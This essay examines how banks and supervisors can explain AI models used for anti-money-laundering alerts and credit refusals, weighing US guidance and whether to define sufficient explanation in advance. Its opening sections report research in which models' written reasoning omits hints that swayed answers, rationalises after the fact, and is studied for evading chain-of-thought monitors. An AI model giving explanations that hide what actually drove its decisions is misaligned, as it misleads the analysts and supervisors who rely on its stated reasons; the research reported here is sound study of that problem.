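In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning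 that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily a more honest one.

A bank's files contain many hints that an agent may follow without mentioning them in its explanation. If an analyst once wrote "probably fine" in a customer's file, the agent may close a new alert because of that remark but give the customer's regular salary as the reason.

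Another experiment produced much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the opposite. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By their measure, this rationalisation affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did badly in the first experiment and almost perfectly in this one, because a model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced its answer.

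How far to trust a model's written reasoning may depend on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that a model uses to work out an answer from reasoning that only justifies one. On tasks too hard to do without written steps, the models they tested needed considerable help to hide what they were doing. If an agent has to add up 60 payments across four accounts, its written sums are therefore probably part of how it got the total. If it can identify a payment as a likely salary without written steps, it may produce the reasons afterwards. Researchers who monitor models in this way have since found that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the text is less complete as evidence.

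OpenAI and Anthropic have given users of some reasoning models a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so a bank may be reading one model's summary of another model's account of how it reached its answer.

### What circuit tracing adds

Circuit tracing examines a model's internal computation. Researchers first train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a particular prompt, they trace which features activate which others to produce the answer. They then suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the trace predicts.

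Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught at school, carrying the one. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, the trace showed the model working backwards from that answer to find steps that led to it.

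A trace of the model's computation is better evidence than the model's own account, because an experiment can contradict the trace. But Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those traces captured only part of the computation. Anthropic estimated that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. At three hours per alert, tracing 5,000 alerts would take 15,000 hours, or about nine analysts for a year, and a customer's file is far longer than those prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a bank renting a model lacks. A supplier might use it to investigate a serious failure, but a bank cannot yet use it to explain everyday decisions.

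### One text, two legal duties

Whether the agent's written reasons are good enough depends on what the law requires of them. An agent's note could contain the kind of checkable reasons that DNB wanted from bunq's analysts, even if it does not describe the agent's real reasoning. If the agent writes that the employer has 14 staff and has filed accounts for nine years, another person can check both facts and judge whether they justify closing the alert.

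A refusal of credit is different, because a lender would break the American rule on refusals by giving a reason that played no part in the decision, even if the reason was true and sensible. A lender using a language model would have to test whether changing the stated factors changes the decision, and repeat each test many times because the output varies. It would be simpler to have the language model collect the documents and leave the decision to a model that people can interpret.

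### The American guidance of April 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had used since 2011. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying that guidance to anti-money-laundering systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible and based more on principles.

Explanation plays a modest role in the Federal Reserve's guidance. Validators should assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. They can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the Federal Reserve says different assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore defend an opaque monitoring model by comparing it with a second model, without explaining either, which DNB's 2021 position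 does not allow.

The agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore cannot object just because nobody understands a credit model, but can object to unlawful refusal letters or to lending that endangers the bank.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these technologies new and fast-changing. For such tools, the Federal Reserve refers banks to their own risk management and governance. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Among the systems a bank might use against money laundering, it therefore covers a tree ensemble but not fixed rules or an AI agent.

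The guidance can cover only part of a system. Suppose a language model sorts payment descriptions into categories such as "salary" and "gift", and a logistic regression turns the categories into a score. The guidance covers the regression but not the language model. If the language model wrongly labels the students' payments as salaries, the validator may check the regression and find nothing wrong with it.

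### Examining "super intelligence"

In November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the systems that the April guidance had left out. The title follows a recent presidential order. The OCC uses the term for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it includes ordinary chatbots. The OCC wrote the framework with help from AI, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

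The framework suggests grading a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much the bank lets it do on its own, and how closely people oversee it, and giving less weight to its technical sophistication. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Three versions of the alert agent could use the same language model. The first drafts a note for an analyst, who makes the decision, the second closes alerts by itself, and the third can also block accounts. All three would count as highly complex on a grid that grades models by complexity and importance. Under the framework, the bank might control the first lightly and the third strictly. This seems sensible for agents, because a bank can easily limit what an agent may do but cannot make a rented model simpler.

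Explanation comes up in several of the framework's sixteen components, though it is not a component itself. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability, reversibility, autonomy, effects on customers and several other factors that a bank might consider when it classifies a use. On compliance, the framework warns that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach, but does not change the bank's legal duties.

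The part on model risk treats some existing principles as instructive. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their work to systems whose output varies or whose suppliers keep updating them, and may match the rigour of testing to the importance of the use. Before deploying a system, they may document its purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must step in. The OCC groups testing with documentation and auditability under "assurance", which means evidence that controls still work. A bank could have excellent evidence that its controls work and still not know why its agent closed a particular alert.

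### Does control replace explanation?

On one reading, US supervisors are giving up on explanation for language models and relying on limits, tests and logs instead. The April guidance lets validators choose another form of evidence even for traditional models, and the November framework mostly covers what a system may do and who can stop it. Some suppliers have wanted this for years. Google, which sells AI to banks, argued in a paper on the older guidance that regulators should rely primarily on testing outcomes. It called explainability useful but gave it less weight.

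On the other reading, these controls only supplement explanation. The OCC presents its framework as an addition to existing model risk and compliance practices. Lenders must still tell applicants why they were refused.

The second reading fits the law better, and the first probably describes what will happen in uses where no law requires reasons. If an agent summarises meetings, for example, a bank loses little by checking a sample of the summaries without examining how the model wrote them. Transaction monitoring falls between these cases because the bank does not owe the customer an explanation, but a mistake can let a crime continue.

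Logs help analysts check an agent's explanations. The bank's software records which files an agent opened and which searches it ran, so the agent cannot misreport them. If an agent writes that a student's employer is a genuine company, but the log contains no search of the trade register, an analyst knows that the claim has no basis. In this respect an agent can be easier to examine than a tree ensemble, an older and much smaller model that takes all its inputs at once and so leaves no such record.

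Limits on the agent's authority help less. Suppose the agent may close alerts on its own only if the customer received less than €5,000 that month. The students received €1,200 each, so the agent can close all their alerts within that limit. Tests with invented payrolls could reveal the problem, but the bank would still have to find out whether the agent accepts any regular payment as legitimate, misreads the trade register or copies earlier analysts. So even a bank that relies on testing to find mistakes will want some explanation to fix them.

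### Silence and waiting

RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticized the agencies for leaving AI out of the updated rulebook just as banks were building it into lending and trading. The criticism overstates the exclusion, because the guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies promised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, but gave no date.

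The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the 2011 text suited language models badly and slowed banks down, but objects to removing it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. Several agents may also work in sequence, each using the output of the last, so a flawed decision can affect later ones before anyone notices. The bank can barely explain a single decision, and it may then have to explain the whole chain.

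PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were asking banks about AI in routine examinations. Banks were therefore answering questions on a subject for which the agencies had published no expectations.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the case for waiting in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for banks, had similarly complained that examiners sometimes applied outdated expectations and made banks hesitant, according to PYMNTS. It also asked regulators to consider the risk of not innovating, since criminals use AI too.

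The research on written reasoning gives this argument some support. If supervisors had ruled at the start of 2025 that a bank could explain a language model by storing its reasoning, the Anthropic experiment would have undermined the rule within months, after banks had built systems to comply with it. But uncertainty about methods is a weaker reason for supervisors to set no expectations about results. A supervisor can expect a bank to show why an alert was closed and let the bank choose the technique.

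Banks also remain responsible while they wait for guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical while AI is changing this fast, but insists that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners can use tools they already have. Open Banker similarly points out that model risk specialists have already developed ways to govern and test AI models. These tools work better for testing language models and agents than for explaining them, because most assume that the bank can examine the model or at least its inputs.

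The November framework fills part of the gap, though the OCC says it sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. They will probably do so anyway, because it would be foolish to ignore the questions their examiners have. Morrison Foerster already recommends the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider.

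State regulators have said more. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) described attorneys general urging Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance.

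Supplier secrecy is the hardest problem for a bank to solve by itself. For the models it covers, the April guidance acknowledges that a supplier might withhold code, data and methods, but still describes understanding the model's design and development data as sound practice for the bank. Bowman called the separate guidance on suppliers vague and said the agencies were rewriting it. A small bank has little power to make a large AI company reveal how it trained a model. It would have a stronger case if the rewritten supplier guidance listed what a supplier should disclose, because every bank could ask for the same things.

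## Should sufficient explanation be defined in advance?

A supervisor could go beyond a list of what AI suppliers must disclose and publish a definition of a sufficient explanation, so that banks know before an examination what it will accept.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a legal command a rule if lawmakers set its content before people act, and a standard if a court or official sets it afterwards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. By this definition, DNB's demand that a bank be able to explain its monitoring system is a standard.

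Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, including for situations that may never occur. They are easier to use, because drivers and judges do not have to work out the answer each time. A rule is therefore most worthwhile when the same question comes up often. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

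### When a definition pays for itself

Suppose a supervisor spends €2,000,000 on a definition for transaction monitoring, including research, consultation and trials. Without the definition, judging one system costs €60,000, counting the bank's lawyers and documentation as well as the examiner's time. With it, judging a system costs €10,000. The definition covers its cost after

2,000,000 / (60,000 − 10,000) = 40 systems.

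But the definition will not fit every system. It may make one bank produce explanations that nobody uses and accept a poor explanation from another. If these problems cost an average of €30,000 per system, the saving falls to €20,000 per system, and the definition saves money overall only if it covers more than 100 systems. If they cost €50,000 or more, it never saves money, however many systems it covers.

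Revisions raise the threshold further. The table assumes that each one costs €1,000,000 and that misfit stays at €30,000.

| Revisions in ten years | Total cost of the definition | Systems needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2 million | 100 |
| 1 | €3 million | 150 |
| 4 | €6 million | 300 |
| 9 | €11 million | 550 |

This somewhat understates the benefit of revision, which should improve the fit. If four revisions reduced the cost of misfit to €10,000 per system, the threshold would be 150 systems instead of 300. A supervisor that never revised its definition would save money at first, but misfit would probably grow as banks changed their systems.

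The supervisor also pays for the definition, while banks receive most of the savings. If banks bear 80% of the cost of judging a system, the supervisor saves only €10,000 per system and needs 200 systems to recover its €2,000,000, even if the definition fits all of them. A supervisor that considers only its own budget will therefore write too few definitions. The cost looks easier to recover at the European level, where one definition could cover far more banks than in the Netherlands, though their systems would also vary more.

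All these sums leave out the harm that explanations are meant to prevent. A definition that helped banks catch many more money launderers could be worth writing even if it covered only ten systems. But it would not be worth writing, even for a thousand systems, if it led banks to stop thinking about their models once the models had passed.

### What firms gain from a definition

A bank about to spend €5 million on a monitoring system wants to know whether the supervisor will accept its explanation of the system. If the supervisor judges systems case by case, the bank may find out only after it has spent the money. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes the likely effect as a paradox. Broad principles are supposed to let firms innovate in how they comply, but firms that do not know what enforcers will accept may behave quite conservatively. Asking the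 supervisor first would only partly solve the problem, because an informal answer may not bind the examiner who arrives three years later. Detailed rules do not guarantee certainty either, as the banks that hesitated over capital models found.

A definition also helps supervisors treat similar cases the same way. Suppose two banks buy the same monitoring software and give their analysts the same list of five factors for each alert. One examiner accepts the list, while another demands an experiment to show that the list helps analysts. The second bank then pays more to control the same risk. However, the cases may differ, because one bank's analysts may have used such lists for years while the other's are new to them. A supervisor could also have a central team compare examiners' decisions without publishing a definition, but the banks would have to trust that the supervisor was being consistent.

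Hindsight is a more serious problem. After a scandal, an examiner knows which pattern the bank missed, and any explanation that omitted it will look obviously inadequate. Black reports that lawyers in particular criticise principles for letting regulators act retrospectively. Courts give firms some protection. The tribunal in the bunq case rejected alleged breaches that DNB could not prove, and Black saw early signs in 2008 that the British tribunal for financial regulation might demand considerable precision about what the regulator had told firms. But bunq waited more than three years for its ruling, and many banks would rather write extra documents than sue their supervisor. A supervisor could deal with much of this problem without a definition, by announcing stricter expectations before it applies them.

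Small firms would probably gain the most from a definition set in advance, since they lack the staff to work out what the supervisor will accept. But it would help a small bank only if the bank could meet it. A definition written with large banks in mind might require an annual experiment on groups of analysts, which a bank with only three analysts could not run.

### What a definition could get wrong

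The main objection to defining sufficient explanation in advance is that uses of AI differ too much. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Coglianese, 2023) treats this variety as the central challenge for regulators and recommends flexible strategies. A single definition for mortgage refusals, money-laundering alerts and trading models would have to be either very vague or wrong for some of them.

Kaplow's analysis contains a good reply, because it separates the timing of a legal command from its complexity. Lawmakers can write a complicated rule in advance, with different requirements for different cases, and an official can apply a crude test afterwards. Variety is therefore a reason to write several definitions instead of one. In *Navigating the Neural Network*, Hammer (2024) proposes classifying financial AI by its potential impact and risks so that regulators could tailor their demands for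 explanation. Hammer's examples include biased financial advice, trading models that end up colluding, and flawed models for managing a bank's capital and liquidity. An explanation that exposed bias in the advice would do little to help anyone detect collusion.

However, each additional definition costs money. Suppose a tailored definition costs €800,000 and reduces the cost of misfit from €50,000 to €10,000 per system. It pays for itself once it covers more than 20 systems, which is realistic for credit scoring but perhaps not for an unusual trading model that only five firms use.

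Explanation methods can also become obsolete quickly, and banks in DNB's 2021 study said this made it hard to choose one. A definition that named a method might force banks to keep using it after better ones appeared. A supervisor can reduce this risk by defining the result instead. It could require, for example, that an alert's score usually falls below the threshold when the bank removes the stated reasons from the data. Even this requirement would become obsolete if banks replaced their scoring models with agents that produce no score.

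A fixed test also encourages box-ticking. Black uses the term "creative compliance" for following the form of a rule while avoiding its substance. If a definition requires five factors for each alert, a bank could list the size of the payment, the average payment that week, the average that month, and two more versions of the same fact. But firms that are unsure what is required also tick boxes, by documenting everything. Black favours a tiered system, in which detailed rules support the principles in some areas and the principles cover gaps in the rules. Under such a system, the examiner could reject five factors that amount to one. The bank would lose some certainty, but it would still know that it needed five factors.

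Finally, a definition may effectively prescribe a type of model without naming it. If it required that a person with a calculator be able to reproduce any score in ten minutes, only small models, such as a short regression or a small decision tree, would pass. A supervisor can guard against doing this by accident by testing its draft on several kinds of model before publishing it. If only one kind passes, the supervisor should either change the draft or openly defend the restriction. Case-by-case judgement can hide the same restriction more effectively, because an examiner who trusts only regressions can reject other systems one at a time without publishing anything that would show the pattern.

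### When is it worth banning complex models?

Such a restriction could be justified if complex models let lenders do things that the regulator would forbid but cannot see. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out mathematically when this is the case. (Two of them also ran the FinRegLab tests.) In their theory, a lender builds a model and a regulator sets limits on it, but the regulator can understand only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. The regulator can either ban every model too complex for such a summary to describe fully, or allow any model whose summary has the weights it prescribes.

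One of their illustrations uses two facts about loan applicants, whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Suppose that half of the applicants have defaulted, half have a home credit line, and the two are independent. The lender and the regulator agree on the average score. They also agree that a past default should lower the predicted chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. In ordinary times, people with a home credit line repay more often, so the lender adds 4 points for it. The regulator wants to subtract 6 points because it worries about a recession, when people with a home credit line would repay less often.

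| Policy | Distance from the score the regulator wants |
|---|---|
| Allow only models that use nothing but past defaults | 3 points |
| Allow any model, but prescribe the weight on past defaults | 5 points |
| Allow any model, but prescribe the weight on the home credit line | 0 points |

Under the first policy, the model ignores the credit line, so its scores are 3 points too high for applicants who have one and 3 points too low for the others. Under the second, the lender obeys on past defaults but follows its own view on the credit line, which makes the error 5 points. A summary designed to describe the model as accurately as possible would still concentrate on past defaults, because they account for most of the variation in scores, and would miss the credit line, which is the only point in dispute.

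The ban is therefore better than the general summary here, but worse than a summary aimed at the disagreement. If the disagreement were smaller, even the general summary would be better than the ban. For example, if the regulator wanted to add 3 points for the credit line, the lender's model would be off by half a point and the simple model by 1.5 points.

In general, the regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if

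min E[(f_L − f_R − s₁)²] < min E[(f_R − s₂)²]

Here f_L is the lender's preferred prediction for an applicant, f_R is the regulator's, and E is the average over all applicants. The terms s₁ and s₂ are linear formulas in the variables of the summary and the simple model, respectively, and "min" means that each is chosen to fit as closely as possible. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot express. Requiring full transparency is therefore inefficient whenever the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal model.

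The conflict disappears if the lender and the regulator agree about every applicant's risk and differ only in which groups of applicants they care about. A flexible model can be accurate for each group, while a simple model may have to lose accuracy on one group to gain it on another. This assumes that the lender has enough data on the groups that matter to the regulator.

Other assumptions also make the regulator's job easier than it really is. The lender cares only about the average squared error of its predictions, and the regulator only about the average squared distance from its own ideal. The regulator knows exactly what it wants and knows the data as well as the lender does. The lender also doesn't respond to the prescribed weights by changing the rest of the model, whereas a real lender might look for another way to get the result it wanted.

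### The test on credit card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The imaginary lender's model was a tree ensemble that used 518 variables to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. The lender accepted everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%, and the imaginary regulator wanted smaller differences between ethnic minorities and the majority. The general summary used the five variables that best predicted repayment, while the targeted summary used the five that best predicted whether a borrower belonged to a minority.

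| Model | Majority's lead in approval rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble without limits | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable regression, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable regression, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |
| Tree ensemble with general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Tree ensemble with targeted summary | 0.0 points | 0.1031 |

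With either summary, the ensemble predicted repayment better than both regressions and had a smaller gap in approvals. But the average gap in scores was larger for the ensemble with the targeted summary (4.0 points) than for the regulator's regression (3.5 points).

In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model predicted defaults in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. In the recession, the average squared error was 0.1778 for the ensemble without limits and 0.1752 for the regulator's regression. The general summary reduced the ensemble's error to 0.1564, and the targeted one reduced it to 0.1555. Both tests support allowing complex models with some explanation, but targeting the explanation helped substantially only in the first. Neither test involved a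 real regulator or a lender with something to hide.

The research partly supports both sides of the debate. It counts against a general ban on complex models and against a single definition of a good explanation. But the regulator in the theory does define a sufficient explanation in advance, separately for each harm, by deciding what the summary must show.

To help detect money laundering, a supervisor could require banks to show how regular payments from a company affect a customer's score. That would have helped with the 300 students who forwarded criminal money only if someone had already suspected such a scheme. A supervisor therefore also needs general explanations to find problems nobody has thought of, and has to change its targets as criminals change their methods.

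### Case-by-case judgement needs good supervisors

Britain relied heavily on broad principles before the financial crisis. In 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, was promoting a "more principles-based approach", although its handbook still ran to several thousand pages (Black, 2010). That September customers began a run on the mortgage bank Northern Rock, and a parliamentary committee concluded that the FSA had failed in supervising the bank. Black writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules did not do much better. The crisis is therefore poor evidence for returning to detailed rules.

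*Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) concludes that principles can work if regulators have enough staff, information and expertise. Regulators also need independent minds, a variety of perspectives and a plan for dealing with complexity, which may include fixed rules at strategic points. *Principles based securities regulation*, a blog post about a draft of Ford's paper, quotes Ford's view that regulators had put too few people and resources into supervising Northern Rock and into the American programme for large investment banks.

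*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and recommends management-based regulation, which requires each firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and keep checking that the plan works. The regulator supervises this process. Many food regulators already work this way, requiring factories to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. The Dutch requirement of controlled business operations is similar, as is the suggestion by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that firms set their own explainability standards for each use.

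*Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) extends the argument to AI that can perform many tasks, and doubts that even performance standards would work well, because they are hard to monitor and enforce. This is a problem for defining results instead of methods. If a bank's language model drafts letters this month and closes alerts the next, the supervisor would need a separate test for each task. The paper also says that regulators of such AI will need sufficient resources, top talent and constant vigilance, more than in other fields.

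Few supervisors have all of these, and the shortage can be used to argue for either side. Ten specialists could write a good definition in a year but could not examine 300 systems thoroughly, so a definition makes better use of scarce experts. But an examiner who does not understand the definition can do little more than check that each listed item is present. Coglianese suggests that regulators build their data science capacity and consider using machine learning themselves, which would help under either approach.

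Banks need skilled staff too. According to Black, research suggests that compliance systems are the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls, so principles may overload them. Principles also depend on trust between firms and regulators, and can help build it only where some already exists. After years of litigation, bunq and DNB would probably find a detailed definition easier to work with than shared principles.

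### Do unclear expectations keep banks from using AI?

If uncertainty stops banks from adopting useful models, the cost calculation above understates the value of a definition, because it counts only systems that banks build. Suppose ten banks each give up a better monitoring model that would have been worth €200,000. A definition that led them to adopt those models would justify its €2,000,000 cost on that basis alone.

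The evidence that uncertainty about what the rules or the supervisor would allow slows the adoption of complex models is suggestive but weak. Participants in DNB's study gave it as only one of five reasons for slow adoption. The others were the time needed to learn the models and explanation methods, the adequacy of traditional models for many uses, internal hesitation about systems that deal with customers, and the difficulty of maintaining and monitoring complex models. A definition of sufficient explanation would do little about most of these, and the banks did not regard the supervisors' approach as an obstacle.

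In later statements to DNB, the AFM and the EBA, firms also blamed uncertainty, but these are their own accounts of their motives. A manager may find it easier to blame the supervisor than to admit that the bank lacks the skills or that the old model is good enough.

A better test would compare similar banks before and after a supervisor clarified its expectations, as the ECB did in its 2025 guidance on machine learning in capital models. If applications for such models rise noticeably in the following years, and by more than banks' general use of machine learning, that would be much better evidence that uncertainty had held banks back. It would still be hard to separate the effect of clearer expectations from that of faster approvals.

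### When each side is right

Defining sufficient explanation in advance makes sense when many similar systems do the same job, the supervisor knows which harm it wants to prevent, and the definition will last long enough to justify the work of writing it. Refusals of consumer credit meet these conditions well. Lenders issue many refusals for similar reasons, and US law has long specified what a refusal letter must contain without naming a type of model.

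Case-by-case judgement is better when systems are few or differ greatly from one another, when they change faster than the supervisor can revise a definition, and when the examiners are good enough to judge them. Language-model agents meet the first two conditions at present. It is less certain that supervisors have good enough examiners, and a badly staffed supervisor may do better with an imperfect definition.

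Capital models are a special case because the supervisor judges each one before the bank may use it. The bank could still lose the money it spent on development, but the supervisor cannot approve an explanation and later reject it unless something has changed. Requiring prior approval for every AI system would give all banks this protection, but as the Bundesbank warned, the administrative burden would be massive.

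Every bank has to monitor transactions, which favours defining sufficient explanation in advance, but launderers adapt to whatever banks look for, which favours judgement. A supervisor could define a minimum for known schemes, such as showing how the model treats fake salaries, and leave the rest to examiners. It could wait to write this minimum until it had judged 30 or 40 systems. It would then know much better which demands fit most banks, provided that its examiners had recorded their reasons in a form that others could compare.
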